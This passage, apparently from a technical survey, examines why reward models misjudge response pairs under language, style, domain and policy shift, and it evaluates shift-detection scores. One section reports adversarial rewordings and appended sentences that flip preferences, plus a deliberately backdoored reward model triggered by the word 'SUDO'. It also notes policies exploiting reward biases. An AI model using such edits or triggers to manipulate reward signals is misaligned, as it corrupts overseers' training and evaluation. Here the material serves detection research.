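Random words in the prompt reduced accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues had expected, even when the whole prompt was random. They concluded that reward models are fairly insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This insensitivity may be a weakness as well as a strength. A reward model that can still pick the favoured summary when the source text is nonsense must be judging largely by the summary itself. It might therefore fail to notice when a fluent summary misstates its source, even on familiar inputs.

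To detect shift, LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, which combines a pair's two reward scores into one number. Its AUROC for detecting shift was 0.77 at best. Even on fully translated pairs, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified about 60% of the other. These figures measure how well the score detects translated text. LeVine and colleagues did not test whether it could separate the pairs that the reward model got wrong from those it got right.

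The earlier formula for a perfect shift detector applies to their accuracy figures, although they did not make this calculation. In an even mix of English and fully translated pairs, a perfect detector of translation would have an AUROC for errors of only about 0.55. If the energy score predicted errors only by detecting translation, its AUROC for errors would be about 0.52.

### More languages and newer reward models

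Three Western European languages and one reward model from 2023 are a narrow basis for generalizing. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen reward models on a standard set of English test pairs translated into 23 languages. On the translated pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8% on average for ordinary reward models with a scoring layer, and by about 3% for general language models that compared the two responses in writing. The ten best models lost an average of about 6 points on ordinary chat but only about 2 on reasoning, possibly because translation leaves formulas and code largely unchanged.

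Some of this loss comes from poor translation. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, had people remove faulty items, and found that reward models did better when the translations were better. Translating non-English responses back into English before scoring them does not easily fix the problem. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that the resulting scores were unreliable, probably because translation distorts the responses.

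A shift that barely affects one reward model can make another much less accurate. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by language for four reward models. On chat pairs, a model built on Qwen was right 98% of the time in English and 97% in Hebrew. A model built on Llama fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, barely better than guessing. A monitor that flagged every Hebrew pair would therefore be very useful for the Llama-based model but nearly useless for the Qwen-based one.

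Reward models generally do better in languages with plenty of training text. LeVine and colleagues suspected that a base model trained on many languages represents them in a shared form, so a scoring layer trained on English also works on the others. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) goes further, calling English preference data a "lingua franca" for reward models. The performance losses in other languages also seem to be shrinking. According to *CroCo* (2026), a method for training language models across languages, a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family outperforms the models that Gureja and colleagues tested.

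Language also shifts reward scores in a way that pairwise accuracy does not measure. Zhou and colleagues gave reward models the same content in 23 languages and found that scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81). English received the lowest average score. When both responses are in the same language, most of this shift cancels out of the margin between their scores.

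A difference in scores between languages matters when a developer compares scores with a fixed cut-off, for example to block unsafe responses. Zhou and colleagues applied one cut-off to the worse responses from safety pairs in every language. One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but 23% of the worse English responses passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one case, the response that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The reward model preferred the better response in both languages, so neither pair counts as an error by the pairwise definition, but the filter blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

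A separate correction for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by about 61% on average, but it requires language-identification software, which can fail. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool misidentified 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and the pass rate under the English cut-off rose from 50% to 75%.

These results are a problem for the energy score, which treats high reward scores as a sign of familiar input. On the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the energy score would on average rate English as less familiar than Hindi. They suspect that uncertainty inflates reward scores, because languages that were less predictable to the base model received higher ones. Within a single language, however, less predictable chat responses tended to score lower, so a high reward score does not consistently indicate unfamiliar input.

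### New wording and new formats

Shifts that are trivial to a human reader can hurt a reward model's performance more than a change of language. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered English test pairs in 28 ways that should leave the ranking intact, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. They tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of the time and found that models across sizes and types performed substantially worse. The best ordinary reward model on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

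Wu and colleagues tested one of these changes on pairs of mathematics solutions in which every correct solution gave its final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%, although a careful reader would hardly notice the difference. Part of the original accuracy had evidently come from favoring boxed answers, a rule the annotators never intended, and the high score on familiar pairs had hidden this.

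Wu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by training a reward model with an extra penalty, α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², where ỹ is a paraphrase of response y and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On chat pairs, the average loss of accuracy under all the changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, although the penalty used only paraphrases. Accuracy on the original chat pairs, however, dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety pairs, the new model was less accurate than the ordinary one even after the changes, at 73.1% compared with 75.3%.

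### From chat to mathematics and code

Translation and paraphrase keep the content fixed, so any loss of accuracy comes from the change in form or from flaws in the rewriting. A change of domain also changes the questions, so accuracy may differ because the new questions are easier or harder. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that a test on held-out pairs from the training domain shows only whether a reward model learned that domain's preferences. Its experiments train a reward model on one domain and test it on others without first showing it any examples from them.

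Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, report results in both directions. They built reward models on six small language models and trained them on either 2,000 chat pairs labelled by an AI system or 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. The table shows average accuracy on test sets of 200 pairs each, so differences of a few points mean little.

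| Test pairs | Trained on chat | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Chat, responses paraphrased | 68.7% | 46.7% |
| Chat, responses in French | 64.5% | 48.4% |
| Chat, responses in Spanish | 66.2% | 48.5% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 98.8% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 60.4% |

The size of the visible change is a poor guide to the harm. Code looks nothing like chat, but the reward models trained on chat were as accurate on code as on new chat pairs. Paraphrasing the responses, which preserves their meaning, cost more than 6 points. (This doesn't prove that the move to code was harmless, since a reward model trained on code might have scored much higher.)

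The move between chat and mathematics is the closest match to semantic shift. Labels that mark correct solutions don't indicate which of two chat answers is more helpful, and reward models trained on those labels performed at chance on chat. Reward models trained on chat scored little better than chance on one mathematics set and 59% on the other. Other reward models trained on mathematics ranked nearly all of these mathematics pairs correctly, so the task was possible.

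The difference affects how well shift detection predicts errors. If reward models trained on mathematics start to receive chat, a perfect shift detector would predict their errors with an AUROC of about 0.81 on an even mix of familiar and shifted pairs. For models trained on chat, the AUROC would be about 0.63 if they start to receive RewardBench mathematics, because they also make many errors on chat, and 0.50, which is chance, if they start to receive code. Razin and colleagues do not report these AUROCs, which are calculated from the accuracy figures in the table.

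The labels alone don't determine what a reward model can judge. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit reward models, which derive a score from the probability that a language model gives to a response. With the same base models and the same chat pairs, these reached 73.7% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, compared with 51.3% for ordinary reward models. Perhaps they made better use of mathematics that the base models had already learned. But the higher accuracy may come from the format, because only the correct solutions in these pairs have a boxed answer, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely more heavily on superficial features of wording.

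### When the preference itself changes

Covariate and semantic shift both leave existing judgements unchanged. In a third kind of shift, the inputs stay the same but the better response changes, so P_new(y|x) differs from P_train(y|x). This can happen whenever people have different preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on responses that differ in style but not in correctness, with prompts that favour different styles. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs. The test has no unshifted version for comparison, so unfamiliar preferences may explain only part of the remaining 30%.

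If users state their preference in the prompt, a reward model can in principle follow it, and a monitor can at least detect that the request is unusual. Often users don't state it. Suppose a company trains its reward model on the choices of customers who like long explanations, then sells the product to people who want short ones. The new customers may send the same prompts and receive the same responses. Any shift detector that uses only the inputs would then give the same scores as before, while the reward model's error rate could rise sharply.

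## Why reward models make errors on familiar inputs

A change in users' tastes can raise a reward model's error rate even if the inputs stay the same, but many errors occur when neither has changed. The reward models in the previous sections misjudged roughly a quarter to a third of held-out pairs from their own training distributions. These errors have several causes, and a monitor that catches errors from one cause can miss errors from the others.

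### Annotators who disagree

Many preference labels hide disagreement among annotators. *Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses: MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

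One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other left the choice to personal preference in 53. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, and neither side was clearly mistaken. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements that researchers analyzed in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, played a part in 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

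Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose annotators would split 60 to 40 on 30% of pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest. A reward model that always sided with the majority would still contradict a randomly chosen annotator on 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5% of pairs. Labeling each pair by majority vote helps, but small panels are unreliable on close questions. If 60% of all annotators favor one response, a panel of five will choose the other about 32% of the time.

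Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that more data won't reduce it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Random labeling mistakes, such as misreading a response, have a similar effect on tests, because a wrong reference label makes a correct judgement look like an error. These mistakes do less harm in training, where they mostly average out over many similar pairs as long as they are independent and fairly rare.

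Ordinary reward models give little sign that annotators disagree about a pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* describes one trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most of them called the pair a tie. A large difference is therefore weak evidence that people agree. The researchers also trained reward models on every annotator's judgement to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. This raised the AUROC for distinguishing pairs where annotators disagreed from pairs where they agreed by 0.16.

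A shift detector is unlikely to flag the necklace question, since the prompt and both answers are ordinary. The disagreement would be visible in the individual votes, or in the output of a model that predicts how widely votes will spread. Review may not help much, though. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a stronger language model, but they leave aleatoric uncertainty out of their routing score because they expect a better judge to add little where people disagree.

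### Annotators who share a mistake

When annotators share a mistake, it can't be detected from their votes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a test pair that asks when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The better response gives August 2, 1776, and the worse one gives July 4, which many people believe is correct. If 60% of annotators chose July 4, the training loss would be lowest when the reward model gave that response a 60% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in its favor. More labels from the same people would make the reward model's estimate of that margin more precise but would not correct the mistake.

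As in the Monty Hall example, the reward model agrees with the majority's label, but the answer key shows that label is wrong. Testing on held-out pairs can't reveal the error if the same annotators labelled them, and comparing several reward models wouldn't help if they all learned from these labels. A shift detector would also miss it, because questions about famous dates are familiar. Finding the error requires information from outside the labels, such as an answer key, an expert, or annotators who don't share the belief.

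It is hard to measure how many errors arise this way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports results for a leading reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The model scored the dataset's best answer above a language model's answer in only 28.4% of pairs. This is suggestive, but some of the language model's answers may also have been true, because the researchers counted an answer as worse when an automatic measure rated it too unlike the reference answers.

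The training of the Skywork models provides stronger evidence that many labels favor the worse response. The developers started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and discarded 14 million after checks by people and language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that in an early version of this work, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back improved the model at every stage. Some of the bad labels came from AI systems and others may have been random slips, so the result doesn't isolate mistakes that people share. But it suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind would not have removed the errors.

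### Features that usually go with quality

A reward model can learn a misleading rule even from correct labels, because good responses tend to share features other than quality. Length is the best-known example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and some annotators may like length for its own sake.

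When a reward model can't tell which of two answers is correct, it can still use length to guess. If longer responses win 60% of the time, the best guess is that the longer one is better, with a reward margin of 0.41. A developer who then keeps the higher-scored response will pick the longer one every time, rather than 60% of the time. This may partly explain the observation by Wang and colleagues that reward models amplify a mild imbalance in the data into a strong link between length and reward. Guessing by length reduces the total number of errors, but it concentrates the remaining errors on pairs where the shorter response is better.

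In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer, which said that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

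RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether style affects a reward model's accuracy, using 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. In most pairs the same language model wrote both responses, so the reward model can't pick the better one just by recognizing the stronger writer. Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Matching every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per pair. In the easy comparisons the better response has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the worse response has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate at all three difficulty levels.

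| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with relabelled discarded pairs (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
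| Wang and colleagues, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

In 2024 the model with the best overall score did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, and it was right on only 28.4% of those in mathematics and 30.7% of those in code. Scores have since risen sharply. Xu and colleagues report 78.9% on the hard comparisons for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it judges, and the best Skywork model reaches 93.5%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which tests a method for guiding language models as judges, reports an overall RM-Bench score of 91.5% for its best version, slightly below the 92.8% of the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model. Style still affects even the best model in the table, which is wrong on 6.5% of hard comparisons and 3.1% of normal ones.

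Better training data evidently explains much of the difference, because models trained on ordinary data still show the old pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on an earlier public Skywork dataset of about 75,000 pairs, and it scored 42.4% on the hard comparisons. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, as we would expect if the model had relied heavily on style to get the easy ones right. They used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so part of the improvement comes from tuning to the test.

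The correction also made the new model worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to training pairs that ranked a much longer answer above a short refusal. Length did correlate with quality in those pairs, so reducing their weight removed useful information along with the bias.

A shift detector would miss most errors caused by style, because both short answers and long, formatted ones are common in the training data. A developer could instead take two responses the reward model has compared, rewrite them in the same style, and score them again. If the model's preference changes, style probably decided the original result.

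### Different rules that fit the same labels

Several rules can also fit the training data equally well, as with the boxed answers in the previous section. Which rule a reward model learns may then depend on its base model or even on the random seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same data and found that they often preferred different responses despite having similar accuracy. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and summarizing news accurately. They had one reward model choose the best of several sampled responses, then scored its choice with the others. Models from other pretraining runs gave the choice much lower scores than the model that had chosen it. Models from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's mistakes. These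 differences in scores remained when the models were larger.

Combining reward models removes some of these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five models from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Models from different runs make more varied mistakes, so more of the mistakes cancel out.

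Averaging the scores of five reward models can't cancel a mistake that all five make. Suppose a user asks whether margarine can replace butter in a recipe. One response says yes, in the same amount, and the other gives a numbered list of considerations but never answers. If all five models have learned to give lists higher scores, they will all score the worse response higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of such a shared leaning when they trained policies against the reward models. On the conversation task, about half of the responses became lists when the policy was trained on the combined score, and the same happened with three of the five individual models. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labelled data, so the reward models can't simply have copied a preference for lists from the annotators. On the other tasks, Reddit summaries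 doubled in length, and news summaries from policies trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

This is only indirect evidence about familiar inputs, because by then the trained policies were generating responses unlike the labelled ones. But the reward models stayed fixed throughout, so their biases must have been present before the policies exploited them.

A shift detector that uses only the training data can't tell such reward models apart. Disagreement among them can flag a pair on which their learned rules give different answers. To catch mistakes they share, a developer needs an independent judgement, or at least a reward model with different training data and a different base model.

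### Small edits that reverse a preference

A reward model may rank a pair of responses correctly and then reverse its preference after a slight rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines this failure as one where an edit preserves the content of both responses and leaves the human preference unchanged, but makes the reward model favor the worse response. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One response suggests breathing exercises, and the other expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. Rewording both in a more casual tone made the reward model score the second response higher.

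In one test, researchers identified the words that most affected each response's score and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, repeating this up to 15 times or until the preference flipped. On a set of harmlessness pairs, this reversed 41.0% of the correct preferences of the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model. In a second test, they ended the better response with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse response with a sentence praising it as safe. This reversed 36.0% of the correct preferences. A third test used a reward model that had been deliberately corrupted during training, and inserting the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences.

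These rates would greatly overestimate how often errors occur in ordinary use, since the researchers searched for edits that cause them. Some of the reversals from added sentences may also not be errors, because a good answer is arguably worse when followed by a warning that it may be misleading.

The same work proposes detecting the edited pairs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers averaged these features over each response, took the difference between the two averages, and trained a small classifier on that difference to tell edited pairs with reversed preferences from the original pairs. For comparison, they trained an identical classifier on the reward model's raw internal activity. The table gives the AUROC for the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model on the harmlessness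 pairs, with the edited pairs as the positive class.

| Type of edit | Raw activity | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.988 |
| Rewording by Claude, absent from the classifier's training | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| Added sentences | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Added sentences with new wording | 0.746 | 0.975 |

The sparse features clearly work better than the raw activity, and much of their advantage carries over to new edits. However, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% on the text that Claude reworded, so a threshold set on one kind of rewording may not suit another. Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers processed the data. They computed the sparse features for each token (a word or part of a word) and then averaged them, but they averaged the raw activity directly, which could have discarded useful detail.

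A more serious problem is that the positive cases were all edited pairs that the reward model got wrong, and the negative cases were all unedited pairs that it got right. The classifier could therefore reach a high AUROC by recognizing edited text without learning anything about errors. Testing it on edited pairs whose preference did not flip would separate the two explanations. Without that test, the result shows that the features can detect edits, but not that they can predict reward model errors.

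An ordinary shift detector would probably miss the reworded pairs. It measures distance in the raw activity without using examples of them, and even a classifier trained on such examples did little better than chance with that activity. The added sentences are easier to detect. A simpler check for both is to reword the responses several times and see whether the preferred one changes, though this takes extra computation and the rewording must preserve quality.

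### The same step with a different policy

In some systems, the correct label can change while the text stays the same. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, usually by how likely each step is to lead to a correct final answer. To create training labels, developers have a policy finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it succeeds. That success rate depends on the policy as well as the step.

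Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let r be the reward model's score for a step, q₁ the success rate of the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The term r − q₁ is the reward model's own prediction error, and q₁ − q₂ is the effect of changing the policy.

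Suppose a geometry problem has two possible next steps, a clever substitution and a plain check of each case. A strong policy succeeds 90% of the time after the substitution and 80% after the case check. A weak policy succeeds 30% of the time after the substitution and 60% after the case check. A reward model that is perfect for the strong policy scores the substitution at 0.9 and the case check at 0.8. It therefore ranks the two steps wrongly for the weak policy, even though r − q₁, its error for the strong policy, is zero.

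Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in visual mathematics problems. When the policy matched the one used to produce the labels, the reward model's errors on familiar problems varied but centered around zero. Its errors were much larger on an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. In a separate test, a weaker policy with 2 billion parameters completed the solutions. The reward model overestimated this policy's chances of success even on familiar problems, and overestimated them more on unfamiliar ones. These results concern individual scores. If the weaker policy lowered the success rate of every step by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the steps would still be ranked correctly.

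A shift detector whose only input is the problem and the steps so far gives the same result no matter which policy finishes the solution. A direct check is to have the current policy finish the solution several times and measure how often it succeeds. With 16 attempts, the standard error of the success rate is at most 12.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 30%. Qiao and colleagues instead combine several reward models and give more weight to those with lower scores. This counteracts overestimation, but the adjustment does not depend on which policy is in use, so it could also lower scores that were already correct.

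### Are these errors really hidden shift?

One possible defense of shift detection is that an input can seem familiar even when the training data contains few examples like it. The data may include thousands of health questions but hardly any that pair a long, confident, false answer with a short, correct one. Perhaps every error on a seemingly familiar input occurs where similar training examples are this scarce, and a finer-grained detector would flag the input.

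This is a plausible account of many style errors. Wang and colleagues improved hard accuracy just by reweighting existing pairs, which is also the standard correction for covariate shift. Some of the edits that reverse preferences may also move responses into gaps in the data. But these gaps must be narrow for the account to work. If the longer response wins in 56% to 63% of pairs, the shorter one wins in up to 44%, so such pairs are common. Pairs of a short, correct answer and a longer one with a single false word may well be rare, though.

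Other errors don't fit the account at all. Adding thousands of questions like the one about the necklace would not make annotators agree. When two reward models trained on the same data disagree about a pair, only one is wrong, even though both had equally little data near that pair. In the geometry example, the same step could appear in the training data any number of times without showing how a new policy would continue from it. If a developer treated the policy as part of the input, changing the policy would count as shift. But a detector that flagged the new policy would flag every step that policy continued, including those the reward model still ranked correctly.

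The claim that errors occur in thin regions of the training data is uninformative if the regions can be arbitrarily small. Almost every new pair has wording that never occurred in the training data, so a small enough region around it contains no data, even if the reward model gets the pair right. And if someone identifies thin regions by looking for errors, then errors occur in thin regions by definition, just as a model is right on all familiar inputs if "familiar" means that its predictions meet human expectations.

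The claim is testable only if someone defines the regions before looking at the errors. It would then predict that error rates fall as the number of training pairs in a region rises. The question about the Declaration of Independence shows how that prediction can fail. Ten thousand more labels from annotators who believe the answer is July 4 would add training pairs to the region without reducing the reward model's error.

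## What the common detector scores measure

Counting the training pairs near an input requires a definition of "near", so developers usually rely on scores they can compute directly. Some of these scores use only the reward model's outputs, some use its internal activity, and others need a second model. The scores measure different things, and a score can be misleading about shift, error, or both.

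### Margin and maximum probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline for classifiers that uses the highest class probability, max P(c|x), and treats low values as a warning. If the two responses in a preference pair are treated as the classes, this probability becomes sigmoid(|d|), where d is the margin. Flagging pairs with a low maximum probability is therefore the same as flagging pairs with a small margin. Both measure how far apart the reward model scores the two responses.

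Ranking pairs by |d| itself avoids a rounding problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so all pairs with larger margins tie. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit precision or rescaled outputs, because rounding can make this baseline look worse than it is.

The margin can be large on very unusual inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks. Reward models have a similar weakness, because their output layer is usually linear and a score can keep rising as a feature becomes more extreme. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for every bullet point, and no training response had more than ten. A response with forty bullet points would score 12 higher than an equally good response with none, and a margin of 12 corresponds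 to a confidence above 99.99%.

The margin also fails to reveal confident errors on familiar inputs. If a long health answer with a false claim scores 3 points above a short, correct one, the reward model's confidence is 95%, and a monitor that flags small margins will accept the pair.

### Ambiguous labels and scarce data

A small margin can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, because people disagree about the pair, or epistemic uncertainty, because there is too little training data to tell which response they would prefer. One model's margin doesn't show which kind is present, but comparing the predictions of several models can.

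Let p be the probability that a model gives to response A being better, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be its entropy, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the prediction is certain. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + epistemic part.

The aleatoric part is the average of H(p). The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, or how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is right. The table shows this calculation for two equally plausible reward models.

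| Probability that A is better, from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit |
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 bit | 0.29 bit | 0 |

In the first row, both models predict that people will split evenly, as they might over the gold and silver necklaces. In the second row, each model is nearly certain, but their predictions contradict each other. More labels would help in the second case but not the first. In the last row, both kinds of uncertainty are low, yet if B is the better response, both models are wrong.

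Reward models also differ in where they place randomness. *RewardUQ* follows the usual assumption that each response has one fixed reward and that chance enters only when a person chooses between two responses. Any uncertainty about a score is then epistemic. Other reward models predict a mean and a variance for each score, where the variance represents noise in the reward itself. This noise pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. "Reward uncertainty" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

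### The energy score

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, before converting these numbers into probabilities. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed using the logits f_c(x) directly:

S(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x)), summed over the classes c.

The energy S is low when at least one logit is high, and a high energy is treated as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. In the paper's example, a classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which was unlike its training data. The energies were much further apart, at −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the house number.

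LeVine and colleagues carried this score over to reward models by replacing the logits with the rewards r₀ and r₁ of the two responses. To see what the result measures, write m for the mean of the two rewards and d for the margin r₀ − r₁. Then r₀ = m + d/2 and r₁ = m − d/2, so

S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))
= −log(exp(m) · (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)))
= −m − log(2 cosh(d/2)).

The second term depends only on the size of the margin d. The first term is the mean reward m. Preference training leaves part of m undetermined, because adding any amount s(x) to both scores changes m by s(x) but does not change d. Whether the reward model is right depends only on the sign of d.

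| Pair | Rewards | Margin | Probability for the higher-scored response | Mean | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.25 | −2.20 |
| Limericks | −4.0 and −5.5 | 1.5 | 82% | −4.75 | 3.80 |

A monitor that flags energies above zero would flag the limericks and accept the summaries, even though the reward model gives the same probability in both cases. The whole difference of 6 comes from the mean rewards. The margin has much less influence. Increasing it from 0 to 4 raises the probability from 50% to 98% but lowers the energy by only 1.32. If prompts differ in mean reward by several points, those differences will affect the energy much more than the margin does.

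In ordinary classifiers, too, adding any c(x) to all the logits has no effect on the class probabilities, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom to treat −S(x) as the logarithm of an input's density, up to a constant. That interpretation requires training that also fits the density of the inputs, which preference training doesn't do.

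The part of m that training does determine measures quality rather than familiarity. LeVine and colleagues justify the energy score by saying that a class's logit rises as an input comes to resemble that class's training examples. A reward model has no such classes. Half of its training responses were the worse ones in their pairs, and training lowered their scores relative to those of the better ones. Two new responses that closely resemble the rejected ones will tend to get low rewards, and their energy score will then indicate that they are unfamiliar.

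Training can lower the energy of familiar pairs by widening their margins. If a training step could move the two scores freely, it would raise the better response's score and lower the worse response's score by the same amount. That would leave m unchanged but widen the margin of a correctly ranked pair, which lowers S. This drop in S comes entirely from the margin, which a developer can measure without m. In a real network the scores share weights, so m also moves, but only as a side effect.

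The 2020 energy paper sees a loss of information in the step from energy to maximum probability. For a reward model, the relation is

log sigmoid(|d|) = S + max(r₀, r₁).

Adding the higher reward cancels s(x). This step seems to discard information in a classifier, but in a reward model, part of what it discards is s(x), which the labels never determined.

The best explanation for the energy score's partial success is that m can vary systematically with the input even though training doesn't determine it. The results on translated text suggest that m or the margin varied with language in that reward model. But training doesn't ensure that m will change in the same direction for another reward model or another shift.

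### Distances between features

A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, which the output layer turns into a score. Feature-based detectors measure how far a new input's features h lie from those of the training data. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix. A classifier usually has one mean per class, and the detector uses the distance to the nearest. A reward model has no classes, so one mean for all the training responses is the simplest equivalent.

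The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance D gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response with features (2, 0) has D² = 1, while one with features (0, 2) has D² = 16, even though both are two units from the mean. An alternative score, the distance to the nearest few training examples, doesn't assume that the features form a single cluster.

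These distances can only detect differences that the features represent. In Li and colleagues' experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the network classified 95% of familiar images correctly. But its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, so the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance at detecting the dogs.

Distances can also be large for reasons that don't affect the reward. If the output layer in the numerical example used only the first feature, the response at (0, 2) would get the same score as a response at the mean, (0, 0), despite its large distance. A Portuguese recipe might have a large distance for this reason, if its features differ from those of English recipes mainly in directions the output layer doesn't use. Conversely, a familiar health answer with a false claim could lie close to the mean.

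### Input density

A density-based detector uses a separate generative model to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. For text, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and

log p(x) = Σ log p(token | earlier tokens).

A density score estimates p(x|in), the density of an input x under the in-distribution data, and a low value is a warning of distribution shift. Optimal shift detection needs the ratio of p(x|in) to p(x|out), but the score provides no information about p(x|out).

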